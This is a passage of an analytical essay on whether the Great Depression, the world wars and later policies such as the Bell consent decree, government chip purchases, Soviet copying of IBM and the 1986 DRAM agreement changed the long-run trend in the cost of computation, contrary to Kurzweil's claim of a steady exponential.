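Addition speed also misses real improvements. The Marchant multiplied five times as fast as the Burroughs, but the draft appears to rate it on addition alone. The Marchant would have finished Moravec's mix of seven additions per multiplication about 2.2 times as fast. The index doesn't show this gain, but it is small for thirty years compared with the nearly 700-fold gain that Kurzweil's formula gives between 1905 and 1935.

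A 1946 contest in Tokyo, which Nordhaus recounts, suggests that addition, at least, hadn't improved much. The US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan competed against a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers of three to six digits, and the calculator operator took 120.

The industry still grew quickly. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made a total of about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and about 910,000 by 1920. Far more offices had machines, but new machines did little more computation per dollar than earlier ones.

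### How wrong could the early figures be?

Nordhaus warns that his estimates for the years before 1945 are "subject to large errors". Sources disagree by as much as a factor of three about the performance of the same early machine. Many of the machines couldn't multiply, so he assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition. For machines that worked by counting upward, he assumed a memory of one number.

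Errors like these could easily hide a slowdown or a modest speeding up in the 1930s, but they are less likely to hide Kurzweil's trend. Suppose a source overrates a 1929 machine and underrates a 1939 machine, each by a factor of three. A measured gain of 1.06-fold would then conceal a true gain of about 9.6-fold, which is still short of 13-fold. To hide the trend in a regression on many machines, most of the errors would also have to lower the estimated growth.

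They could be biased in the same direction if Nordhaus's method consistently missed some kind of improvement, such as faster multiplication or automatic printing, and the statistical range around his estimate doesn't allow for this. So "almost no progress before 1945" is too strong. A fairer reading is that the cost of arithmetic fell slowly, and that nobody has good evidence that it halved every three years.

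Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, support part of this with the Koh and Magee dataset. They kept only the machines that set a new record when they appeared, so their results describe the frontier rather than typical machines. They tested six measures of progress in computing, data storage and communication, most of them going back to the nineteenth century, and rejected growth at a constant rate for all six.

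Nagy and colleagues could not tell what should replace it. The trend might have accelerated gradually, with ever shorter doubling times, or it might have had two constant rates with a break between them, as in Nordhaus's account. Two rates fit slightly better in five of the six cases, but Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to choose between them. Kurzweil's double exponential ranked a close third. They thought Nordhaus treated the break dates as technological revolutions, and they declined to do the same. They also asked why a model that allows two trends shouldn't allow more.

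If progress accelerated gradually, it was already speeding up when the Depression came, and a slowdown in the 1930s would have been a real departure from the trend. If the rate instead jumped sharply in the 1940s, the Depression fell within a long period of slow progress. The test does reject the simplest account, in which progress continued at one constant rate through the Depression and every other period.

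### The office-machine business in the slump

The history of the firms is easier to follow than the price of a calculation. The early 1930s were bad for most makers of office machines. National Cash Register and Remington Rand mostly sold their machines outright, and they lost much of their business when customers stopped buying new equipment. IBM fared better because it rented out its punched-card machines. Customers who cut back on new orders usually still paid rent on the machines they had and bought cards for them. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, gambled on a recovery by keeping the factories running and storing what they made.

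The gamble paid off in 1935, when Congress passed the Social Security Act. The federal government now had to keep earnings records for about 26 million workers, and IBM had the machines in stock. For this work IBM also developed the collator, which merged two decks of punched cards into one. The company's revenue roughly doubled in the second half of the decade.

The Social Security contract is a problem for Jurvetson's claim that innovation is exogenous to the economy, at least for that decade. The Depression was the main reason for the Social Security Act, which created the largest bookkeeping job in the country. The Depression therefore hurt some makers of calculating machines and eventually helped the one that would dominate computing after the war. It affected the industry even though these effects may have partly cancelled out.

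It is hard to say whether any of this made calculation cheaper. More revenue for IBM doesn't mean more arithmetic per dollar, and the IBM Type 601, which could multiply numbers punched on cards, came out before the Social Security contract.

### Was the 1930s a good decade for technology?

The economist Alexander Field has argued for years that the 1930s were one of the most technologically progressive periods in American history. That would make it less surprising if computing came through the Depression undamaged. His evidence is total factor productivity, the output per unit of labor and capital combined. Economists use its growth as a rough measure of technical and organizational progress.

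The older view was that productivity growth fell below its trend between 1929 and 1941 and that the war then made up the shortfall. Robert Gordon takes a middle position in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Field (2017) writes in *Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that Gordon accepts at least moderate progress in the 1930s but calls the war perhaps the most important contributor to the great leap in productivity. In Gordon's figures, total factor productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year in the 1930s and 3.4 percent a year in the 1940s.

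Much of the disagreement is about which year should divide the periods being compared. In a slump, firms keep factories and some staff that they don't fully use, so measured productivity drops even if no technical knowledge has been lost. Economists therefore prefer to compare years when the economy was near its peak. Gordon divides his decades at 1940, when the United States had not fully recovered. Field prefers 1941, the last year before full mobilization. Less than 5 percent of the military spending of 1940–1945 had taken place by the attack on Pearl Harbor.

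One year matters here because a low reading in 1940 takes growth away from the 1930s and adds the same amount to the 1940s. If slack had held productivity in 1940 about 8 percent below its potential, correcting for it would make growth equal in the two decades, at roughly 2.6 percent a year. Slack could plausibly account for a good part of the gap, though an 8 percent shortfall seems large for slack alone.

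Field also disputes Gordon's view that firms learned to produce more efficiently during the war and kept what they had learned. He calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing was lower in 1948 than in 1941. Factories had mostly learned to mass-produce ships, aircraft and weapons, and peacetime customers wanted other things. Field thinks the roads, bridges, tunnels and hydroelectric works built between 1929 and 1941 did much more for later output than the war plants the government paid for.

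Both economists therefore accept that technical progress continued in the 1930s, but they disagree about how much. This is only indirect evidence about computing, because an economy can gain a great deal from better roads while its adding machines stay the same. Nordhaus's figures suggest that something like this happened.

### Failed banks and missing inventors

Patents give more direct evidence about invention. In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas (2014) compared American firms in counties with severe bank distress to firms in other counties. Firms in the distressed counties produced fewer and less important patents, especially in capital-intensive industries. But many research-intensive firms were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital, so innovation suffered less nationally than in the distressed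 counties.

Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti (2023) found in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* that patenting by independent inventors fell sharply in the areas the Depression hit hardest and stayed low for a long time, mostly because the inventors lost access to money. Patenting by large firms rose, so the Depression seems to have moved invention from individuals to companies.

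These studies give the best support for a version of Kurzweil's averaging argument, in which gains in one place offset losses in another. They also show how an average can hide a large effect. A national patent count would miss most of the harm to independent inventors, and nobody can count the machines those inventors would otherwise have built.

Neither study is about calculating machines, but both kinds of inventor built early computers. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, built one of the first relay calculators in New York. Konrad Zuse built his first machine in his parents' apartment in Berlin with money from family and friends. The American evidence suggests that the Depression was easier on projects like Bell's than on projects like Zuse's, so it may have influenced who built the early computers even if it didn't change when they arrived.

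### Did the economy snap back?

Kurzweil gives no figures in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* for his remark that the economy "snaps back" after a slump, but American national accounts allow a rough test. Real output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, returned to its 1929 level in 1936, and was only about 10 percent above that level in 1939. Had output grown by 3 percent a year from 1929, close to its long-run average, it would have been 34 percent above its 1929 level by 1939. Ten years after the crash, output was still about 18 percent below that path.

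The American economy got back to that path around 1941, as rearmament gathered pace, and then rose well above it during the war. Kurzweil is therefore right that it eventually returned to something like its earlier trend. But the return took twelve years, a long time for an economy to snap back, and a huge increase in government spending drove much of the final recovery. As Field notes, few dispute that wartime spending and easy money brought the economy to full employment very quickly. The return also didn't replace what people had gone without. Measured against the same 3 percent path, the output lost between 1930 and 1940 totaled nearly three times everything the country produced in 1929.

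Even a complete economic recovery would not have repaired computing under Kurzweil's own equations. In his appendix, the rate at which people learn to build better computers depends on what they already know, W, and on the resources they devote to computing, N:

dW/dt = c × N × W

Here c is a constant, and computing power is proportional to W. The percentage growth rate of computing power at any moment is therefore proportional to N. If a depression cut N to half its normal level for four years, computing would make only two years' progress. When N recovered, growth would return to its normal rate, but computing would remain two years behind where it would have been. At a doubling time of three years, every later machine would be worse by a factor of about 1.6.

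In this model, computing catches up only if someone later spends more than normal on it. In the example, spending 50 percent above normal for four years would exactly make up the loss. IBM's growth after 1935 could reflect extra spending of this kind, and government spending on calculating machines during the war almost certainly was extra.

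## Did the world wars leave the trend unchanged?

Nordhaus's best estimate for the start of rapid progress in computing is 1944, during World War II. Moravec, who believes in the long exponential trend as firmly as Kurzweil does, also writes that the pace "quickened" when electronic computers appeared during the war. He puts the gain at a thousandfold for 1900–1940 and a millionfold for 1940–1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to about two. This timing counts against the claim that wars had no effect, but it doesn't disprove it, because electronic computers might have been about to arrive anyway.

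There is little evidence on whether the First World War changed the trend. Kurzweil's list has no machine from 1914 to 1918, and the price data from those years are too thin to show a change in either direction. Production figures are slightly better. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates that manufacturers made about 780,000 calculating machines between 1911 and 1920, against 120,000 in the decade before, but a ten-year total can't show a dip in a single year such as 1917.

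The First World War did affect computing through the US Navy, but too slowly to appear on a price chart for 1918. *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history *Creating the Computer*, describes how the Navy set up a board of inventors under Thomas Edison in 1915, which led to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1923. The Navy began building a large code-breaking unit in 1921, and in the early 1930s it started processing intercepted messages on IBM punched-card machines. Vannevar Bush, an engineer at MIT, told the Navy that the IBM machines were too slow, and a small secret group at MIT built a faster one. The Navy had at least seven copies of it by the end of the Second World War and used them against Japanese codes.

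### Who paid for the machines of the 1940s?

The Second World War period has enough machines to examine one by one. The table lists the main ones, and "before the war" means before September 1939.

| Machine | In use | Who paid | Main purpose | Planned before the war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Laboratories Model I | 1940 | Bell | Designing telephone circuits | Yes |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | Zuse's backers and a German aviation institute | Aircraft calculations | Partly |
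| Later Bell relay calculators | 1943–1945 | US government | Anti-aircraft gunnery | No |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Mostly IBM | Scientific tables, then Navy work | Yes |
| Colossus | 1944 | British government | Breaking the Lorenz cipher | No |
| ENIAC | 1945 | US Army | Artillery firing tables | No |
| EDVAC | about 1951 | US Army | General calculation | No |

The war played no part in Bell's first relay calculator. George Stibitz, a mathematician at the company, built a small binary adder from telephone relays in 1937, and Bell built the full machine because its engineers had to do long calculations with complex numbers to design filters and amplifiers. The war then led the government to pay for larger relay machines to test and improve the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns. Some of Bell's relay computers stayed in service well into the 1950s.

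The Harvard Mark I also began in peacetime. Wikipedia's *Harvard Mark I* says Howard Aiken took the idea to IBM in November 1937 and Thomas Watson approved the money in February 1939. The machine began running at Harvard in 1944, and the Navy took it over for the rest of the war. IBM's engineers had war work by then, so the war may well have delayed the machine.

The Mark I shows what a rich company thought worth building in 1939. It was an electromechanical calculator, with a motor-driven shaft turning its counter wheels, and it did about three additions a second. ENIAC, paid for by the Army, did 5,000, and it ran its first real problem about a year and a half after the Mark I started running. The comparison slightly overstates the war's effect, because Aiken settled his design in the late 1930s and electronic parts improved a lot in the next few years. Still, no peacetime sponsor had committed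 to an electronic machine close to ENIAC's size.

### Enigma, Lorenz and Colossus

Captions to Kurzweil's chart often say that one of its machines cracked the German Enigma cipher. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil credits a relay-based "Robinson" machine that he attributes to Alan Turing, but that description conflates two different machines.

The German armed forces used a cipher machine called Enigma. Turing designed the bombe to attack it, and Gordon Welchman made an important improvement to the design. The British Tabulating Machine Company, IBM's British licensee, built the bombe from electromechanical parts. The bombe searched for the Enigma settings that could have turned a guessed phrase into the intercepted text. It did no arithmetic, so it doesn't naturally belong on a chart of calculations per second.

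Lorenz was a larger cipher machine attached to a teleprinter, and the German high command used it to communicate with its generals. The "Robinson" in Kurzweil's essay is presumably Heath Robinson, a partly electronic machine of 1943 that the mathematician Max Newman proposed for attacking Lorenz messages. It compared two loops of paper tape at high speed, but the tapes kept slipping out of step. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, replaced one of the tapes with electronic circuits that generated the same pattern. His machine, Colossus, had roughly 1,600 vacuum tubes and began attacking Lorenz messages at Bletchley Park in February 1944. Ten Colossus machines were working by the end of the war.

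The two efforts did overlap. In early 1942 the German navy changed its Enigma machines, which multiplied the possible keys by 26, so a day's work for the code breakers took about a month. *Military Roots* describes how the British brought in experts from their radar laboratory and the Post Office to speed up the code breaking with electronics. By the end of that year the British could read U-boat messages again, largely because of captured code books. They still had no working electronic solution for Enigma, and electronics first succeeded against another cipher, Lorenz.

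Colossus is good evidence that the war affected the curve, since nobody would have built it in peacetime. It is also an odd point on the curve because it compared and counted symbols, and someone has to decide how much of that equals one calculation. After the war the British dismantled most of the machines and kept the project secret until the 1970s.

Colossus was built for the war and was probably the fastest digital machine in the world at the time, but the secrecy kept nearly all later designers from learning about it. It could help engineers build later computers only through the few people who had worked on it. One of them, Newman, set up the group at Manchester that ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory in 1948.

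### An Army machine that missed the war

US Army gunners used firing tables to aim. Each combination of gun and shell needed its own table, and each table required calculating thousands of trajectories. One trajectory took about 20 hours with a desk calculator and perhaps 15 minutes on a differential analyzer, a mechanical machine for solving equations of motion. U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) describes how the work piled up in early 1942 despite added staff. That June the Army hired the analyzer at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School and ran it day and night alongside its own.

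John Mauchly, a physicist at the Moore School, suggested an electronic machine that year, and the Army signed a contract with the university on June 5, 1943. The first agreement paid $61,700 for six months of research, and nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22. Colonel Gillon, the officer who pushed the project through, expected "formidable opposition" because success was so uncertain, but he thought the need was urgent enough to justify the risk.

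ENIAC could calculate a trajectory in about 30 seconds, but the wartime need for it had passed by the time it was ready. The Moore School finished assembling it in the fall of 1945, after Japan's surrender, and its first serious job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

Wartime urgency also made ENIAC a worse machine for the money. Its designers could have used mercury delay lines, which store numbers as sound pulses traveling through a tube of mercury and hold far more data per vacuum tube, but Gillon insisted on proven electronic counters to avoid losing time. U.S. Army Ordnance says war conditions also forced the builders to use conventional parts with minimal redesign, which is partly why ENIAC had 19,000 tubes, weighed over thirty tons and could store only twenty numbers.

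The delay lines went into a second machine, EDVAC, which was also designed to keep its program in memory along with its data. The Army paid for EDVAC, but sources differ slightly on the contract. The 1961 Army history says that Gillon obtained a new, separate contract for it, while *Description of the ENIAC*, by Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, lists both machines under one Army contract. The design work probably began under the old contract, and a later one covered construction.

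EDVAC was slow to appear, but its design spread quickly because the Army was open about it. In the summer of 1946 the Moore School taught the ideas to visiting engineers, including Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge, whose EDSAC was running by 1949. British secrecy about Colossus, by contrast, slowed the spread of its design.

Machines therefore became much faster before computing became much cheaper. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the typical machine of the 1940s is about 94 times as fast as the typical machine of 1900–1939, but the cost of a given amount of computing is only about 3.6 times lower. Military customers were paying for speed. The large falls in cost came in the following decades, so any assessment of the war's effect on price-performance has to include the postwar years.

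### What the war did to Zuse

The German side looks very different. Ptak (2009), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, lists thirteen computers from 1938 to 1945, and Konrad Zuse built six of them.

The army called Zuse up in 1939 and released him about half a year later to work as an engineer at the Henschel aircraft company. Wartime funding then began to help him. The German aviation research institute paid part of the cost of the Z3, a relay computer that he demonstrated in May 1941. It read its instructions from punched film, and many historians regard it as the first working programmable computer. Zuse also built two special-purpose machines for Henschel, which used them to correct for manufacturing errors in the wings of glide bombs.

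Allied bombing destroyed the Z3 in Berlin in December 1943. In early 1945 Zuse moved its successor, the Z4, out of the city and eventually hid it in a village in the Bavarian Alps. The Z4 had no regular customer until 1950, when the technical university in Zurich rented it. During the war, Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer also proposed an electronic computer with about 2,000 tubes, but the German authorities declined to fund it. By Zuse's account, they expected to win the war before it would be ready.

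The war set German computing back by perhaps five to ten years. The setback doesn't appear on the chart because the frontier machines of the later 1940s came from America and Britain.

### Would electronic computers have come anyway?

American Heritage's *Tech High and Higher* makes the popular argument that an urgent need, a great deal of government money and the necessary technology came together only during the war. On this reading, the war brought electronic computing forward by years.

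The other reading is that the technology was ready and the war only determined when electronic computers arrived. *Military Roots* gives this view a lot of support, although it calls the war the "catalyst". The British physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams was counting nuclear particles with electronic circuits in the early 1930s. Turing described a theoretical general-purpose computing machine in 1936. Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma had a prototype electronic calculator working at National Cash Register by 1940. John Atanasoff built an electronic adder in Iowa the same year and showed it to Mauchly in 1941. IBM also had a small electronics project. Flowers had been using tubes in experimental telephone equipment through the 1930s, so he knew they seldom failed if left switched on.

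When this many people are working on the same idea, losing any one of them doesn't delay it much. The war stopped several of them. Atanasoff left Iowa to work for the US Navy, and Desch went on to build bombes for it. *Reckoners*, Paul Ceruzzi's history of early computing, describes a computer, evidently Atanasoff's, that stalled in the last stage of construction and never did any useful work. Some of these projects might have got further in peacetime.

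But the pre-war projects were small. Atanasoff's machine had about 300 tubes, and ENIAC had about 19,000. Making that many tubes work together costs much more than showing that a tube can add, and it isn't obvious who would have paid for it around 1943 without a war. Insurance companies and census offices already had punched-card machines that did most of what they needed.

Some of the technology that was ready before the war also depended on the military. Governments in the United States, Britain, Germany and France paid for radar research in the 1930s, and radar circuits had to handle the same kind of fast pulses as an electronic computer. J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, said that his experience with radar electronics had been crucial. The War Department had also paid for much of the work on differential analyzers. Without the Second World War, there would presumably also have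 been less rearmament, and some of these technologies, supposedly independent of the war, would have arrived later.

The best evidence for deciding between the two readings would be the plans and budgets of IBM and National Cash Register from about 1940, if they showed how large an electronic machine each company expected to build and by when. IBM began selling an electronic multiplier in 1946, after research it had begun before the war. This supports the second reading, though the machine had only a few hundred tubes.

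Neutral countries are another possible test. Sweden stayed out of the war and had good engineers, but it didn't finish its first electronic computer until 1953. This is only weak support for the first reading, because a small country might have been behind anyway, and the Swedes had American designs to learn from.

The fall in computing costs after 1945, about 45 percent a year for a decade, is harder to interpret. If military money had pushed computing ahead of its natural course, progress might have slowed when the wartime contracts ended. Progress continued either because the technology was ready and needed only a start, or because the military kept buying, as it certainly did during the Cold War.

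Without the war, someone would probably still have built a large electronic computer by the early 1950s, but even that delay would have made a big difference. On Nordhaus's growth rates, if the acceleration of 1945 had come five years later, a calculation in 1955 would have cost about nine times as much as it did. With a two-year delay, it would have cost about 2.4 times as much.

### What war production did to costs

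The computers of the 1940s were too few and too varied for statistical analysis. But the United States made many other products in large numbers during World War II. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) treats the war as a natural experiment, using the costs of these products to test whether a surge in demand speeds up improvement.

Unit costs usually fall as a manufacturer's total past output, or experience, rises. The manufacturer may be learning from production, or costs may be falling for other reasons and attracting more buyers. In peacetime, experience also tends to rise in step with calendar time, so a regression can't easily separate their effects.

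The war reduced both problems. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, more or less regardless of price. In 1943 an official review board reminded the War Department that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose steeply and then fell, so it no longer increased steadily over time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at about 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labor per car kept falling.

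Lafond and colleagues worked from the model

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

where c is unit cost, Z is cumulative production and t is time. The number b measures how strongly costs respond to experience, and a is the rate at which they would fall even if nobody made another unit. They estimated both from three sets of American data:

| Data | Average fall per month | Effect of doubling experience | Share of the fall due to time |
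|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% less labor | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% lower cost | 60% |
| Contract price indices for War Department branches | 0.8% | 7% lower price | 54% |

The third column follows from their estimates of b. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version published in the *Journal of Economic History*, concludes that experience and time mattered in roughly similar proportions.

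The result is fairly solid for the labor data and weaker for the contract prices. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on prices disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include their original estimate. They also had no monthly figures for research spending, so some of the gains they attributed to experience may have come from laboratories. Field's argument about postwar manufacturing also suggests that learning to build bombers cheaply did not necessarily produce lasting progress.

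Lafond and colleagues call the part due to time "exogenous", the word Jurvetson uses for computing, but they mean only that it doesn't depend on how many units of that product a factory has made. It could still depend on the war. In the labor data, this part is about 26 percent a year, many times the normal rate of productivity growth, and some of it must reflect new machinery and wartime research.

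None of the three datasets covers computers separately, and ENIAC was one of a kind, so the study can't show how much the war lowered the cost of calculation. But its findings make it hard to believe that demand has no effect on technical progress in general. A defender of Jurvetson's view would need to explain why computing should be an exception.

### Research contracts and their long shadow

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied wartime research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which President Roosevelt created in 1941, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, an NBER summary of their working paper, puts total spending at roughly $7.4 billion in today's money and says this more than doubled the government's previous spending on scientific research.

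Gross and Sampat matched the contracts to American and foreign patents and made two main comparisons. In the first, they compared American patenting in the technologies the office had supported most heavily with British and French patenting in the same technologies. By 1970 the American figure was more than 50 percent higher.

The second comparison was between American counties with a lot of this research and counties with little. In the counties with a lot, patenting jumped during the war, fell back to its old level afterwards, and then began a long rise. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross gives the example of Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the office paid for MIT's huge radar laboratory. Annual patenting there roughly doubled, returned to normal, and then rose sharply, while other counties in the state stayed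 fairly level.

According to Gross, the counties the office favored did patent more before the war, but their patenting wasn't growing any faster than elsewhere. That makes it less likely that the office simply funded places that were going to do well anyway. Wartime contracts were associated with more jobs later, as well as more patents. In communications and electronics manufacturing, counties with twice as many patents from those contracts had 60 to 65 percent more employment in the 1970s.

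These comparisons measure how far one place pulled ahead of another, so they can't give the effect on the world as a whole. Some of the engineers who made Middlesex County grow would otherwise have worked in Ohio or New Jersey. The gap with Britain and France may partly reflect the damage the war did to those two countries. The Army, not this office, also funded ENIAC. But radar electronics contributed directly to computers, and because the rise was delayed, a chart of Middlesex County that ended in the late 1940s would have shown no effect from the war.

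### An upward bend

The record of the Second World War fits a large upward effect on computing's growth better than it fits no effect. The trend bends upward at the right time, and the machines that produced the bend had identified military customers who wanted them for military jobs. The two statistical studies show that wartime demand and research strongly affected neighboring industries.

The war's contribution to the long-run trend is much less certain. Nagy and colleagues couldn't rule out that progress was already accelerating gradually, in which case some of the change in the 1940s needed no special cause. The war also can't by itself explain why costs kept falling so fast for decades after it ended.

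Kurzweil's statement that nothing affected the progression is therefore probably wrong about the event for which there is most evidence. Jurvetson's word "exogenous" is probably wrong too. It is still defensible to make the narrower claim that neither world war visibly set back the best machine available anywhere.

Even an upward bend in the trend suggests that computing can be slowed. If the Army's half million dollars brought electronic computers forward, they would have come later without it.

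## Have policy and shortages changed the cost of computing since 1945?

After 1945 computers gradually became ordinary products with price lists and regular customers, so the effects of policies and shortages are easier to measure than for the 1930s. Several policies and shortages had large effects, but mostly on a single country or component, and they hardly show in the curve for the world's best machine.

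This is because countries that trade freely can buy much the same leading technology. If one of them puts a 25 percent tariff on computers, its buyers pay about 25 percent more, which sets them back about eight months if computing per dollar doubles every two years. The country's computing per dollar drops once and then grows as fast as before, while the world's barely changes. Changing the world trend still takes a shock that hits the leading firms and their closest rivals together.

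### Opening Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell telephone monopoly under the antitrust laws. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The decree required Bell to license all its existing patents royalty-free and barred it from most businesses outside telecommunications, including selling computers.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared how many later inventions built on Bell's patents and on closely matched patents from other firms. Free licensing raised the number building on Bell's patents by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies. In the published version (2020), they found that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. Computing was well placed to benefit because it was one of the fields Bell had to leave to others.

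The decree probably mattered less for the transistor, Bell's most important invention for computing, because Bell had been licensing it since 1952. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, Bell told the armed forces about the transistor only a week before announcing it publicly, because it feared they would classify it. Classification could easily have had a bigger effect than the decree.

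There is no reliable way to convert a 17 percent increase in follow-on inventions into calculations per dollar. If the extra inventions brought later machines forward by six months, a dollar would have bought about 1.2 times as much computing at any later date, a difference too small to see on a century-long chart. Whatever its size, the gain reached the best computers of the time, because most of the leading computer firms were American.

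### The first customer for the chip

Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government money, although he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding a different approach to miniaturization, and Kilby's circuit didn't fit any of them.

Private buyers were skeptical at first. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes the early integrated circuits as fairly slow, able to replace only a handful of components, and many times as expensive as the transistors they replaced. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against integrated circuits for the System/360, the computer family it announced in 1964.

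Two government decisions in 1962 created a market for integrated circuits. NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract that fall to develop 13 custom circuits for Minuteman. By 1965 the missile program was buying more chips than Apollo, according to the Computer History Museum.

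Slomovic bases the sales figures and the government's share on a 1971 study of the industry by the economist John Tilton. The average prices also come from Tilton.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government share | Average price per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
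| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

The average price fell 21-fold in six years, halving about every sixteen months, while the circuits grew more complex. A passage quoted in the online forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy* gives an even steeper fall for Apollo's chips, from $1,000 each in the first order to $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. But the $15 price was for lots of 3,000, so part of the early drop may be a bulk discount.

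Dividing sales by price gives roughly 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. On those figures, the price fell by about 23 percent each time cumulative output doubled, a fairly normal rate for semiconductors. The orders may not explain all of this fall, since in the wartime data that Lafond and colleagues studied, about half of the fall in costs would have come with time anyway.

According to Slomovic, government buying helped in several ways. Agencies paid high prices for the first units, which made it worthwhile for firms to enter the business, and paid in installments as work progressed, which reduced the firms' risk. They also required a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between competitors. Success in a demanding program also reassured other buyers. Tuomi notes that Gordon Moore, in the 1965 article that gave rise to Moore's law, cited Apollo as showing that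 integrated circuits could be as reliable as individual transistors.

Judging roughly from sales figures, circuit sales would have run at least one to two years behind without government orders. Private customers bought about $22 million of circuits in 1965 and $70 million in 1966. The whole market, government included, had reached the same levels between one and two years earlier. The delay would probably have been longer than that, because private firms bought in quantity only after military and space orders had brought the price down.

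The government sped up the use of the chip, though it probably had little to do with inventing it. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which concluded that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defense-sponsored projects. But price-performance depends on what customers can buy, and the government was the only customer for chips in 1962 and still the main one in 1965. Because American firms led the world in chips, its orders improved the best price-performance available anywhere.

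The government later lost this power. By 1977 it bought only 12 percent of American semiconductors, and the armed forces were struggling to get the most advanced chips. In 1979 the Defense Department started a program to develop very fast circuits of its own, and the cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they feared that security rules would keep them from selling the results. Slomovic reports that Intel had developed a chip with more than a million transistors outside the program and was about to introduce it.

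### The Soviet Union copies IBM

Soviet computing started well. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev had a stored-program computer in regular use by the end of 1951, only two and a half years after the first such machine, at Cambridge. The BESM-6, which Lebedev's Moscow institute finished in the late 1960s, did about a million operations a second. The fastest American machine of 1964, the CDC 6600, did roughly three million, so the best Soviet designs were some years behind but still competitive.

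The bigger problem was with the computers below the best designs. Soviet ministries and institutes had built many kinds that couldn't run each other's programs, and there was little software for any of them. At the end of 1967 the government decided to create a single compatible family, and by 1969 officials had chosen to base it on the IBM System/360 and build it with their East European allies. Copying IBM would give them a huge library of existing programs, but Lebedev opposed the decision.

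IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965. The first machines of the Soviet family went into production around 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Soviet planners set prices by decree, so the delay in years is a better measure than rubles per calculation. At a two-year doubling time, a country seven years behind gets about an eleventh of the computing power for the same real cost.

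An industry that always takes seven years to copy a foreign design improves at the same rate as the leader and stays seven years behind. It falls further behind only if copying starts to take longer. That probably happened in the 1980s, when Soviet engineers had to reproduce chips with hundreds of thousands of transistors. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had perhaps a few hundred thousand personal computers, while the United States had tens of millions.

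The effect of Western policy is difficult to separate from the effect of the Soviet system. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through a committee called CoCom, which restricted sales of advanced computers and chipmaking equipment. But central planning also did a lot of damage on its own. Factories met their targets by producing a certain number of machines, whether or not the disk drives worked, and dissatisfied customers usually couldn't switch suppliers.

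CoCom was already in force when Lebedev's group built machines that were only a few years behind, so the embargo alone can't explain the later gap. But an embargo on chipmaking equipment mattered more once computers depended on chips, from the 1970s on. The two causes probably made each other worse, since an industry that can't import good tools depends more on its domestic suppliers.

None of this seems to have slowed progress at the world frontier. Western computer makers didn't depend on Soviet parts or designs. Soviet engineers might have contributed a good deal to a more open industry, but that loss doesn't appear in any price series.

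### The 1986 chip agreement and the price of memory

Computers keep the data they are working on in chips called DRAM. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's supply. In 1985 the market collapsed, and Intel and several other American firms stopped making DRAM. The remaining American producers accused their Japanese competitors of selling below cost.

The United States and Japan signed an agreement in September 1986. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese producer based on its own costs. Japan agreed to monitor its companies' export prices, including prices charged in countries other than the United States, and its trade ministry issued guidance on how much the companies should produce.

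The price of DRAM usually fell by about a third every year, but after the agreement it stopped falling and rose through 1988. Prices rose most for small buyers, who had no long-term contracts. In advertisements collected by the computer scientist John McCallum, a megabyte retailed for less than $200 in 1987 and around $500 in late 1988. Large computer makers paid much less, but even if their prices had only stayed level for two years, they would have ended up paying more than twice what the usual trend implied.

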